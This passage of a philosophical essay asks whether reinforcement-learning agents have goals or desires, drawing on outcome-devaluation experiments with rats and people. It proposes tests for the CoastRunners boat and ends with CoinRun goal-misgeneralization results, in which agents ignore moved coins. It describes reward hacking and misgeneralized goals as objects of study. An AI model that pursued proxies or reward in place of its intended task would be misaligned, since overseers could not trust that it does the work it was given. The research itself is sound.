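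The theory has a natural way to separate final ends from instrumental ones. It treats an intrinsic desire as a representation that can keep contributing to the reward signal even when it is no longer associated with anything else. Julia Haas draws a related distinction in *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind*. Drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself, while grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding still has a high expected value because it leads to drinking. On the loop course, hitting the target is like drinking the coffee, and the three steps before it are like grinding the beans.

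It is less clear whether the boat's learner has a desire. The theory requires the learner itself to represent target hits and to use this representation to produce the learning signal. In most games, the game's code calculates the reward and passes it to the learner as a number. Haas notes that this is unproblematic in machine learning, where a researcher designs the reward, but that an animal must somehow assign reward to its own sensations, because nothing outside it awards it points. The boat's learner might desire target hits if the scoring code counts as part of it, but otherwise it only receives numbers. A learner would fit the theory better if it had its own network for recognising target hits on the screen and used that network to produce its reward.

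Even then, it might desire the hits or the signal they produce. De Font Reaulx points out in slides from 2026 that if reward is the signal itself, people pursue science and love only as means to activating it. The alternative is that reward consists in satisfying goals we have acquired and pursue for their own sake. Schroeder's theory also avoids making the signal the object of every desire, because an organism desires whatever the representation is about.

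The frozen policy, by contrast, has no desires on this theory, because it no longer learns. If engineers switch off learning, the boat loses its desire for target hits, although it still makes the same turns. A defender of the theory could compare the boat to a person who carries on out of habit after losing interest. But such a person can usually notice the loss and stop, and nothing like that has happened to the boat.

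The theory also has some strange results for living things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this theory, a creature that by its nature could neither move nor feel would still have desires if it represented things and learned in the right way. A reviewer of Schroeder's book objects that the theory makes even desires for food instrumental, because they serve unconscious desires to keep things like blood sugar at certain levels. The reviewer finds it hard to believe that a hungry child reaching for a roll wants only those levels for their own sake.

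### A belief about the action and a desire for the outcome

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in 1990 that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if there is evidence that the action depends on both a belief that it causes a certain outcome and a desire for that outcome. The belief and the desire also have to work together rationally, so that the animal acts because it wants the outcome and thinks the action will produce it.

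An experimenter can test this by changing whether the action produces the outcome or whether the outcome is worth having, as in experiments that devalue a food. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) argue in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that behaviour suited to an animal's environment isn't enough to show that the animal has beliefs and desires, because evolution can produce behaviour that looks rational in natural conditions without them. Only conditions in which the usual connections no longer hold can show whether the animal has them. Likewise, a boat's behaviour on the course where it was trained can't show whether it has beliefs or desires.

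One of their examples is a pigeon that has learned that a small visual signal predicts food, and pecks at the signal whenever it appears. The experimenters then arrange for each peck to cancel the food. The pigeon gradually stops pecking because the signal no longer predicts food. Food then follows the signal again, so the pigeon resumes pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it were pecking in order to get food, finding that food comes when it doesn't peck should not make it start again.

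Suppose the boat now gets points only if it doesn't steer towards a target. A model-free learner could do better than the pigeon, because its estimate for steering towards the target would fall and its estimate for holding back would rise. It would adapt without any belief about what steering does. So adapting to a changed connection between action and outcome doesn't by itself show that both criteria are met.

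A failed test can also mislead. Heyes and Dickinson mention rats that had learned, while hungry, to get sucrose solution. Making them thirsty changed their behaviour only if they had already tried the sucrose and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who tested rats without that experience might wrongly conclude that their behaviour was not intentional.

These criteria concern what controls an action now, so freezing a policy need not remove its ends. Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, describes a model-based learner as an agent with desires plus a "little demon" that edits them. If the agent gives something 10 points of desire but the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the agent's desire for whatever seems responsible. The system as a whole maximises reward, but the agent inside it desires particular things in its model of the world. Freezing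 the policy removes the demon but leaves the agent's existing desires. This is almost the opposite of Schroeder's view that a system that can't learn has no desires.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, accommodates both kinds of view. He argues that reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which use a model of the environment to search ahead can also do what we may reasonably call acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a higher standard for agency itself, taking its essential property to be the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. By that definition, a purely model-free boat is not an agent at all. Stephen Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that no single model of purposive action fits every case.

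### Whether a stored value could be a desire

A model-free boat stores an estimated value for each action, which looks a little like a desire. At a discount rate of 0.9, a boat that has settled into circling has a stored value of about 2.1 for taking the loop. It takes the loop because that value is higher than the one for the channel.

But the estimate of 2.1 doesn't specify what the turn leads to. It would be the same if the loop led to a single prize of 2.9 that ended the race. The estimate gives the boat a value for the turn without representing any target.

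Desires also usually leave open how to satisfy them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet desires a yellow mango and might go to the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on what she thinks will work. But the boat's estimate of 2.1 is for one turn at one junction, so it provides no reason to take a shortcut to the target if someone opens one. A standard objection to treating any disposition to act as a desire, also mentioned in the encyclopedia, is that a woman who tends to stutter would then desire to stutter.

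In some ways, a stored value is more like a belief than a desire. It is an estimate of future reward, and training corrects it when it is wrong, whereas someone who discovers they lack what they want usually goes on wanting it. But a belief normally needs a desire before it leads to action, while a stored value leads to action by itself, so it seems to function partly as a belief and partly as a desire without clearly being either.

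If the boat's disposition to turn is a desire at all, it is probably a desire to make this turn at this spot, which is a strange thing to desire. Someone who grinds coffee only to drink it will stop grinding once they give up coffee, whereas a boat that is no longer being trained keeps turning into the loop after the targets have gone.

Values assigned to situations are better candidates for ends than values assigned to actions. Suppose a boat assigns a high value to being next to a live target and has a model that predicts which moves will take it there. It could use the same value to choose a route it had never tried. That value combines with predictions as Janet's desire combines with her beliefs, though the boat might still value being next to the target only because reward usually follows.

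### A defence of intent without a model

Besides comparing model-free agents to fast human thinking, Ashton and Franklin consider what it takes to intend something. They are interested in this partly because some offences, such as fraud, depend on what someone intended. They start with a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, on which someone does something with the intention of bringing about an outcome if:

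1. they want the outcome;
2. they believe that what they do might bring it about;
3. they act because of that belief.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that an agent wants whatever its reward function directly rewards it for. If training made an action more likely because the action led to a rewarded outcome, they think one could say that the agent believes the action might lead to that outcome and acts on that belief. The boat's belief that turning left might lead to a target hit would then be just a greater tendency to turn left. They admit that this may stretch the meaning of "belief" too far.

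They also consider another of Duff's ideas, that we intend the effects without which we would regard our action as a failure. An agent with stored values might reveal its intentions by something like disappointment. On the loop course, for the boat with a discount rate of 0.9, the last step of the loop has a stored value of about 2.9, of which 1 comes from the target and 1.9 from later laps. If the target gives no reward, the update computes a shortfall of exactly 1.

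This shortfall resembles disappointment about the reward, not about the target. It would occur if the boat hit the target but got no point, but not if a bug awarded the point without a hit. The test therefore suggests that the learner intends to get reward. It gives no result for a frozen policy that no longer compares its estimates with what happens, or for one that never had estimates.

Ashton and Franklin also report the philosopher Markus Schlosser's view that habits can be intentional, but only if the agent has at some point consciously formed a relevant intention. There is no evidence that the boat ever formed such an intention.

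Their conclusion is more limited than their title suggests. A frozen policy looks up actions without reflection, and they say that model-free agents may count as intentional only when we consider them together with their training environment. This view is closer to Dretske's and Butlin's than to Heyes and Dickinson's, because the intention depends on a history that the policy can no longer access.

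### Three boats on the same course

Imagine three boats that make exactly the same turns on the CoastRunners course. None of them learns any longer.

- The **trained boat** has a neural network that learned to circle from reward.
- The **imitator** has a network that learned by supervised learning to copy the trained boat's turns. It never received a reward.
- The **scripted boat** uses a lookup table that an engineer wrote by hand.

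| View | Trained boat | Imitator | Scripted boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Probably has an end | Acts, but not for target hits | No end |
| Butlin on goals | Has a goal | No goal | No goal |
| Schroeder on desire | Only while it was learning, if at all | No desire | No desire |
| Heyes and Dickinson | If it has the right belief and desire | If it has the right belief and desire | No end |
| Butlin on reasons | If it searches ahead with a model | No reasons | No reasons |
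| Ashton and Franklin | Has intentions, given its training course | Probably no intentions | No intentions |

On Dretske's view, the imitator meets the conditions for acting. Like AlexNet, it has inner states that gained control of its outputs because of what they were correlated with. But agreement with the trained boat drove its learning, so its history gives no reason to say that it wants target hits. Targets are still part of the reason the imitator turns as it does, since they explain the behaviour it copied.

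Butlin denies that imitators are agents, because instrumental value explains their actions only by explaining where the training data came from. He reaches the same conclusion about language models that have only learned to predict the next word. Their outputs during training don't affect their later inputs.

This is hard to accept if the imitator's training happens to produce exactly the same network as the trained boat's. Someone could then swap the two files without changing anything else about either boat, even though only one file would have a goal. Butlin accepts a similar result, agreeing that "swampman", an exact copy of an adult human that appears in a swamp by chance, would not immediately be an agent.

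Copying makes the problem worse. If someone copies the trained boat's file onto another computer, the copy presumably still has a goal, since the original training explains its turns. But the original training also explains the imitator's turns, though less directly. Butlin can answer that copying a file preserves what reward produced, while imitation produces something new by a process in which instrumental value plays no role. That difference is real, but it is not obvious why it should matter so much when the results are identical.

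It is also unclear what would happen if the imitator were then trained with reward. If it already circled as well as possible, training might leave its network almost unchanged. Butlin thinks that feedback can give something a function by preserving it as well as by changing it, so the imitator might gradually gain a goal without any change in its behavior or its network. Most people who ask whether a boat wants something probably don't expect the answer to change in this way.

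Heyes and Dickinson's criteria treat identical networks alike. They can also count an untrained boat as having ends. An engineer could give a boat a map that it keeps up to date and a fixed preference for hitting targets, and it would then follow the targets wherever anyone moved them. Butlin would deny that this boat is an agent, because it plans with a model that someone else provided and has learned nothing. His denial would be hard to believe if the boat chased targets all over the lagoon by new routes.

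Heyes and Dickinson's conditions may be too easy for very small systems to meet. The map boat described earlier steers by a short list and two weights. If the list is a belief and the weight for target hits is a desire, then a few lines of code can have a desire. One could demand a richer model, but one would then have to say how rich, which is the same kind of question that Dennett's thermostat raised.

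The scripted boat is the easiest case, since it has no end on any view in the table. Dennett could disagree if the boat's own lookup table were large enough to match a target-seeking boat in every possible situation. The boat would still have no end on the views that require a belief and a desire, because no separate part of its lookup table serves as the desire. To make it seek the finish instead of targets, the engineer would have to rewrite the entries one by one, while in the map boat changing the two weights would be enough.

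On those views, we can't tell whether the other two boats have ends until we know what their networks compute. The trained boat may have learned to predict where its turns lead, or only which turn to make at each point on the lap. Even if it plans, the imitator could match it on this course by learning only the turns. But if the imitator had to copy a planner on thousands of different courses, learning to predict outcomes might be the easiest way to get the turns right.

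## Behaviour that would show the agent wants the rewarded feature

Psychologists had already faced a similar problem with animals. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing in order to get the food, or it may only be repeating a movement that food has reinforced. Both explanations predict the same pressing as long as conditions stay the same.

### Rats that came to dislike their food

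Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two explanations by making the food worthless after training. This method, called outcome devaluation, went as follows:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind of food that didn't depend on pressing.
2. One group of rats then developed an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing, because the experimenters made them ill after they ate it. The control group developed an aversion to the free food in the same way.
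3. Both groups went back to the lever, which no longer delivered any food.

In two experiments, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the rats that disliked the free food. The foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other.

The control group had also been ill and come to dislike a food, so neither the illness nor the dislike can explain the difference. The rats fell ill away from the lever, and none had ever pressed it and then received a food it disliked, so nothing had directly discouraged pressing. To press less, a rat needed more than a habit of pressing. It had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now bad.

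Withholding the food during the test matters for the same reason. In an experiment in *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as other rats while no pellets came, but less than the others once pressing produced pellets again. Even a habit weakens when it keeps leading to something unpleasant, so a test that delivers the outcome can't show whether the animal was acting to get it.

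In 1982 Adams reported that the effect of devaluation depends on the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Psychologists came to call the first group's pressing goal-directed and the second group's a habit, although the two groups had behaved much the same until the food lost its value.

The amount of training may not determine whether behaviour becomes a habit, though. Dickinson argued that an overtrained animal stops taking the outcome into account because it no longer experiences any connection between how much it presses and how much it gets. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* reports that rats that could earn food only while a tone was on pressed less after the food was devalued, whether they had trained for 4, 22 or 66 sessions. So the CoastRunners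 boat's enormous number of laps is not enough to show that its circling was a habit.

A rat can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to habit. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), rats that had been ill once after drinking sucrose pressed less for it only if they had tasted it again before the test, apparently because they had to find out that it now tasted bad. The psychologist Robert Rescorla, however, found that pressing dropped without a second taste.

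Balleine and colleagues think the difference depends on how close an action is to the food. They trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. The next day, rats that had fallen ill straight after a session did less of the second action than rats that had fallen ill six hours later, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sucrose again also did less of the first action. Knowing what an outcome is worth can therefore affect one step in a sequence but not another.

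Changes in hunger raise the same problem, as they did for Heyes and Dickinson's hungry and thirsty rats. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that even overtrained rats adjusted to being less hungry once they had enough experience of eating the pellets in that state. Brain damage can also cause a failure to adjust. Balleine and Dickinson (2000) found in *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning* that rats with damage to a brain region involved in taste learned normally to press levers and pull chains, but devaluation affected their behaviour less. They took this as evidence that the region helps rats remember what an outcome is worth.

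### The difficulty of overtraining people

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people. Producing them should be easy if enough repetition turns actions into habits.

| What people did | Shorter training | Longer training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed a pedal to avoid a shock | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one electrode |
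| Pressed a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Pressed a key to earn coins | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost points |
| Pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Pressed keys for M&Ms or popcorn | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |

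In all five experiments, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value. In the first, responses to the signal for the disconnected shock fell by 74 percent, while responses to the signal for the shock that could still come fell by 2 percent. Longer training did not reliably make people less sensitive to the change. The last two experiments were attempts to repeat the only earlier study that had found such an effect in people.

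De Wit and colleagues warn against reading too much into these failures. People did keep responding somewhat for the devalued outcomes, especially the snacks, and training them for still longer might have made a difference. They cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. Later researchers did induce habits, using a phone game. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training with the game made people less sensitive to devaluation, though the most engaged players, who got more training and more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed.

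It is also easy to mistake goal-directed behaviour for habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some people in the snack experiments kept pressing because they still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They ran a version with 107 students in which one outcome came to mean losing money. Most students clearly adjusted (31 of the 55 with one day of training and 40 of the 52 with three days). Those who adjusted least also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant, so the devaluation had probably not fully worked for them. *Kicking the habit* (2018) raises a similar doubt about earlier experiments, because further tests showed that people knew about outcomes, and this knowledge could have guided their seemingly habitual responses.

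Changing the connection between action and outcome, as in the pigeon experiment, hasn't solved the problem. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues found that this kind of test did not detect habits in people either (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, 2025).

### Seven changes to the boat's course

Human evidence gives little support for replacing such tests with a look at an artificial agent's training algorithm, on the assumption that model-free algorithms produce habits and model-based ones produce goals. De Wit and colleagues report studies in which people who seemed to learn in a more model-based way adjusted better after devaluation, but signs of model-free learning did not predict a failure to adjust. In the phone game, model-free learning was even associated with goal-directed behaviour. A model-free update can also strengthen a policy that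 predicts outcomes, as in the map boat example.

So the boat needs tests of its own. There are at least four explanations of its circling:

- **Fixed movement habit.** The boat makes the same turns at the same points of each lap.
- **Approach to visible targets.** It steers towards any target it can see.
- **Wanting target hits.** It does whatever it predicts will lead to hits.
- **Wanting score.** It does whatever it predicts will raise its score.

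On an ordinary lap, all four produce the same path. An experimenter can freeze the policy, so that the boat can't learn from reward during the test, and then change the course.

| Change | Movement habit | Approach to visible targets | Wanting target hits | Wanting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the targets | Keeps circling | Has nothing to steer towards | Looks for targets elsewhere | Looks for points elsewhere |
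| Move them within sight | Keeps circling | Follows them | Follows them | Follows them |
| Move them, then hide them | Keeps circling | Ignores them | Goes to where it last saw them | Goes to where it last saw them |
| Block the usual route | Hits the barrier | Heads straight for the target, barrier or not | Finds a way round | Finds a way round |
| Swap the left and right controls | Circles the other way | Steers away from targets | Corrects its steering | Corrects its steering |
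| Add a gun that can hit targets | Keeps circling | Keeps steering at targets | Uses the gun | Uses the gun if its hits score |
| Give points for buoys, not targets | Keeps circling | Goes to targets | Goes to targets | Goes to buoys |

If the experimenter hides the targets but leaves them in their usual places, a boat with a movement habit will still hit every one. The experimenter therefore has to move the targets before hiding them, and the boat has to see where they go. A barrier should also be wide enough that the way round initially leads away from the target, because otherwise a boat that steers straight at the target might slide along the barrier and get past it by luck.

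The gun works as a test only if the boat can learn what the gun does without being rewarded for hitting targets with it. The boat could learn on another course, for example, that the gun knocks down posts. If it then uses the gun on targets at its first chance, it has combined two things it learned separately, as the rats did when they pressed less for a food that had made them ill.

A boat's first move after a change may be misleading. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who tries to enter his office building through the doorway he has used for years, even though he knows it is closed for renovations. He then notices his mistake and walks to another door. His first steps were habitual, but he still wanted to get into the building. A boat might likewise begin its old lap before heading for the targets' new position, so an experimenter should also record what it does once it has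 had time to notice the change.

An agent may also have a habit in one part of its behaviour and a goal in another. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats kept pressing a lever after their food had lost its value, but went to the food tray less often. Similarly, the boat could turn into the lagoon by habit and then steer flexibly towards the targets. A single answer for the whole policy would then be misleading.

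### Hits without points

A boat that follows moved targets, remembers hidden ones and finds its way round barriers probably wants either target hits or something that hits bring. The last row of the table distinguishes these possibilities. The reward optimizer that Turner describes in *Reward is not the optimization target* would choose the reward without the completed task. If we count hitting targets as the task, a boat that wants hits for their own sake should choose the hits without the reward.

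On the loop course, the experimenter gives the boat a choice between a route with targets that no longer score and a route with buoys that do. The boat has to be able to tell which objects score. If it goes for the buoys, it wanted target hits mainly as a means to points, but if it goes for the targets, hitting them is a candidate for a final end.

The targets are only a candidate for what the boat wants, because a boat with a movement habit would also reach them if they lay on its loop. Turner allows that an agent can be a reward optimizer without explicitly representing reward or searching for ways to get it. A definition based only on choices would likewise let a boat count as wanting targets without explicitly representing them or searching for ways to reach them. The experimenter should therefore swap the two routes on half of the trials, and use this test only on boats that have already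 passed the other tests. A boat that simply approaches visible targets would follow them to either route, so the tests with hidden targets and barriers are needed to rule that out.

A boat might also want both hits and points. To measure how much it values each, the experimenter can have it choose between one hit that scores nothing and some number of points without a hit, and vary the number. A boat that values hits only as a means to points will choose even a single point over the hit, while a boat that values only hits will choose the hit over any number of points. If the boat chooses the hit over 2 points but not over 3, it values a hit for its own sake at between 2 and 3 points.

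People would probably give mixed results too. Turner thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. Someone who makes that choice may still care somewhat about pizza, so one choice in favour of points would not show that the boat doesn't care about hits at all.

When the policy is frozen, the boat can't steer by a reward that only the training process receives, but it may be able to see a score counter on the screen. To test whether it cares about the counter, the experimenter could make some buoys raise the displayed score without affecting the real one. A boat that went for those buoys would want a higher number on the screen, which is not quite the same as wanting reward.

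Which of these wants an agent is most likely to have may depend on how varied its training was. Turner suggests that if an agent learns many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, all of them could strengthen thoughts about reward, while each task would strengthen its own routines only in its own setting. An agent trained only on CoastRunners lacks this reason for coming to care about score in general.

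A choice of hits over points also doesn't show which part of a hit the boat wants. It might want the target to disappear, or it might want the flash when it touches the target. The experimenter can separate these in the same way, for example with targets that flash but stay in place.

### Devaluation for a frozen policy

The rat experiment applies most directly to a learner. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a simulated version in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for pressing a lever and then going to the food tray. After moderate or extensive training, the reward for the food changes to −1, as if someone had poisoned it.

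The loop course allows an equally simple version. The circling boat's table stores a value of about 2.1 for entering the loop. Several times, the experimenter puts the boat directly in front of the target, gives it a reward of −1 for the hit and lifts it out of the water. The table's value for the last step of the loop falls towards −1, but its value for entering the loop stays at 2.1 because the boat hasn't travelled round the loop since the change. If the experimenter then switches off learning and returns the boat to the junction, it enters the loop as before.

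A boat with a map and a single stored value for target hits would behave differently. The bad experiences would lower that value, and the map would still show that the loop leads to a hit. The boat would therefore take the channel when it returned to the junction, even though it had never had a bad lap. Adams and Dickinson found that their rats combined separately acquired knowledge in the same way.

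If the policy is frozen before the target loses its value and only the reward changes, the boat's observations and memory stay the same, and so do its action probabilities. A policy that plans twenty moves ahead will therefore fail this test, as will a lookup table with four entries. The frozen policy is like a rat that hasn't tasted the sucrose since it was devalued, except that the policy has no way to detect the change.

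A fair version needs some input that tells the policy what a hit is now worth. It could work like this:

1. During training, the boat meets green and red targets in open water. Green ones give a point and red ones take a point away. In the lagoon there are only green ones.
2. The experimenter freezes the policy and turns the lagoon's targets red.
3. The boat starts the race by passing the red targets. It then has to choose a route at the junction, where it can't see them.
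4. The experimenter compares its choices with those it makes when the lagoon's targets are still green.

The boat has to learn outside the lagoon what the colours mean. Otherwise training could directly strengthen "turn away from the lagoon when the targets are red", and the boat would pass the test without predicting anything. It also has to choose while the targets are out of sight, because otherwise it might just veer away from anything red. This version of the test requires a policy with memory, since a policy without it could fail even if it wanted to avoid red targets.

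Another useful check is whether the frozen boat still avoids red targets in open water. If it doesn't, the devaluation has failed, as it probably did for some of Vázquez-Millán's students, and the boat's choice at the junction isn't evidence about habit. Swapping the controls needs similar care, because a boat that can't remember its recent turns can't discover that left has become right, however much it wants to hit a target.

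Even a fair devaluation test that removes the points can't distinguish a boat that wants target hits for their own sake from one with a movement habit. Both will keep going round, because a boat that wants the hits themselves has no reason to stop when they no longer give points. The rat test avoids this problem because illness changed how much the rats wanted the food itself, whereas taking away the points removes only one reason the boat might have had for wanting hits.

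If a boat stops circling when hits no longer earn points, this is evidence that it wanted hits as a means to points. If it keeps circling, it may want hits for their own sake, or it may not want them at all. An experimenter could test this by moving or hiding the targets, which changes how the boat can get hits but not what they are worth. Another test would be to train a boat whose desire for hits depends on something like hunger. Training could reward hits only while a gauge on the screen is below full, and the experimenter could later fill the gauge on a course where the boat had never seen it full. This would be closer to feeding a person M&Ms until they want no more.

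### Eight successes on ten courses

No boat is likely to behave perfectly, so the results will usually favour one explanation only to some degree. Suppose an experimenter moves the targets to new, visible positions on ten courses and the boat hits them on eight. If an explanation implies that the boat has probability p of succeeding on each course, the probability of a particular sequence of eight successes and two failures is p⁸(1 − p)².

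| Explanation | Chance of success on each course | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting target hits | 0.9 | 0.0043 |
| Approach to visible targets | 0.85 | 0.0061 |
| Fixed movement habit | 0.2 | 0.0000016 |

The record is about 2,600 times more likely if the boat wants target hits than if it has a fixed movement habit. Even someone who started out thinking a habit was 100 times more likely should now think wanting is about 26 times more likely.

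But the record is slightly more probable if the boat merely approaches visible targets. The likelihood ratio for wanting over mere approach is about 0.7, so these ten courses provide almost no evidence either way. Success on all ten would have raised the ratio only to about 1.8. If the boat does want target hits, it would take about 275 such courses, on average, to favour wanting over approach by 20 to 1.

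Hidden targets are much more useful than visible ones. Suppose a boat that wants hits finds a hidden target 80 percent of the time, and a boat that only approaches visible targets finds one by luck 20 percent of the time. Each success multiplies the odds that the boat wants hits by 4, and each failure divides them by 4. Four successes on five courses give odds of 64 to 1, far more than the experimenter could expect from dozens of courses with visible targets.

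None of these courses helps distinguish wanting hits from wanting score. As long as every hit scores, both explanations give the same chance of success, so the ratio of those chances stays at 1 however many courses the boat completes.

The experimenter can measure the chances of success instead of guessing them. For the movement habit, they can replay the boat's usual turns on the new courses and count how often these happen to hit a target. Two scripted boats, one that steers towards the nearest visible target and one that plans routes to remembered targets, can provide the other figures. The experimenter should do this before testing the real boat, because the figures would be easy to adjust afterwards to suit a favourite explanation.

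The calculation also assumes that the courses are independent, but ten courses that each move the targets by one boat's length are more like one test repeated ten times. If both failures came on courses where another boat blocked the agent's view of the targets, it may not have known where they were. If it could see them and carried on with its old lap, the failures count more heavily against the claim that it wants to hit the targets.

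### A habit for every case

A deflationist can accept any of these results and say that the boat has more habits than anyone thought. One habit makes it turn towards a target on the left, another makes it go round barriers, and another takes it to places where it recently saw a target. With enough habits, a boat could pass every test in the table. Turner's account of going out for pizza includes several such routines, for example taking a bite when the slice is near one's mouth and one isn't already chewing.

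Some artificial agents have a long list of habits. In *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 571 everyday habits from earlier research, each with a cue that triggers it, and gave their simulated people a selection. These simulated people also have a separate system that predicts the results of possible actions and rates how well each serves a goal. When no cue matches the situation, they rely on that system alone.

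The boat's tests are meant to be situations in which no cue matches. Five of the changes in the table (moving the targets, hiding them, blocking the route, swapping the controls and adding a gun) can occur alone or together, which makes 31 kinds of altered course. A deflationist who has added one habit for each change still has 26 combinations to explain. The existing habits will sometimes combine well enough, but a habit of following visible targets and a habit of turning away from barriers aren't enough to get a boat to a hidden target behind a barrier.

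Explaining the boat's behaviour as a list of habits therefore tends to require a longer list for each new kind of case, while the explanation "it wants target hits" needs no additions. The boat does need to know where the targets are and what its controls do, but it can learn that from the new course.

A list of habits that grows after each test also predicts less than it seems to. Suppose the boat could respond to each new course in four ways, and the list gives no reason beforehand to expect one more than another. The list then gives the successful response a probability of 0.25. If the hypothesis that the boat wants the rewarded feature gives that response a probability of 0.9, eight successes on ten courses favour this hypothesis by about 500 to 1. A deflationist can avoid this problem by writing down the habits in advance, but then the list may turn out to be wrong.

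The reply is weaker if the boat trained on a wide variety of courses. If moved targets, barriers and swapped controls all came up in training, reward could have strengthened a response to each of them, and possibly to many combinations of them. To find a course that was really new to the boat, an experimenter would need to know what the training covered.

The supposed desire can also become more complicated, as the supposed goal of Alexander's robot did. Suppose the boat ignores targets at night, in rough water and whenever a red boat is nearby, even though it can see them clearly each time. Someone who still says that it wants target hits will have to add an exception for each case.

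## What experiments on game-playing policies have found

Researchers have run tests like these on small networks that learned simple games by reinforcement. They usually froze a trained policy, changed either the game or the network's internal activity, and recorded what the policy did next.

A deflationist looks for habits that would explain the experimental results. An interpretationist, who follows Dennett, asks whether attributing an end helps predict the policy's behavior in many different situations. A representationalist, whose view is close to Heyes and Dickinson's, asks whether the network represents an outcome and uses that representation to choose its actions.

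### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The game generates its levels at random, so memorising one series of moves would not have worked.

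When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the policy still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but seems to pursue something other than what earned it reward in training.

A policy that ignores coins will still run into some of them by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

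So the policy probably doesn't want coins. It could want to reach the end of the level, or just have a habit of going right. Langosco and colleagues tested whether it wanted to reach the end wall by making the wall permeable. Each of the 114 times the character reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, so it was not trying to get to the wall. It could still want to get as far right as possible, but a habit of going right and jumping when something is in the way would produce almost the same behaviour. A better test would be a level in which the only route to the right-hand end starts by going left.

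The training process also used a critic to estimate future reward. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the character reached it, yet the character kept going. If the critic's estimates were the policy's desires, the character should have stopped at that point or returned to it.

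Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let agents in the same game ask a supervisor for help. When the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state doesn't represent the coin. If so, a representationalist can't count the coin among the agent's ends.

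A deflationist can explain all of this with a habit of going right and some reactions to obstacles. An interpretationist can reply that the character reaches the end of unfamiliar levels by many different combinations of jumps, and that a desire to get to the right explains them all. But the habit explains them about as briefly without attributing any beliefs to the agent, so I think this experiment favours the deflationist.

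This result is also awkward for views that use training history to decide what an agent is aiming at. Reward depended on the coin in every training level, which is a reason to say that the character's movements are for reaching coins. If so, the character is still aiming at the coin as it runs past. A defender could call this a failed attempt, but someone who runs past a coin they can see and could easily pick up isn't much like someone who tries and fails.

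### Adding variety to the training levels

Langosco and colleagues found that policies went for the moved coin much more reliably when just 2 percent of their training levels had the coin in a random place. Rohin Shah and others replicated the original result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They also trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level, and this agent went to coins anywhere in the level.

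The deflationist will point out that reinforcement explains this difference, since going right no longer always earned reward. But the resulting policy went to coins even in places where it had never encountered one. We can predict this more simply by saying that the policy goes to the coin than by listing its responses to coins in particular places. The interpretationist has the stronger argument here, although all the coins were visible, so a tendency to approach visible coins could also explain the behavior.

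A habit fully explains the behavior of one recent policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy in the form of a decision tree, a series of questions about the board that ends in an action, so people can read the rule it follows. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The policy solved this task consistently but got stuck when either the goal or the lava moved, as the researchers had expected from reading the tree. They call this goal misgeneralization. Langosco's definition, though, requires an agent to competently pursue a different goal, and an agent that gets stuck has lost its skill.

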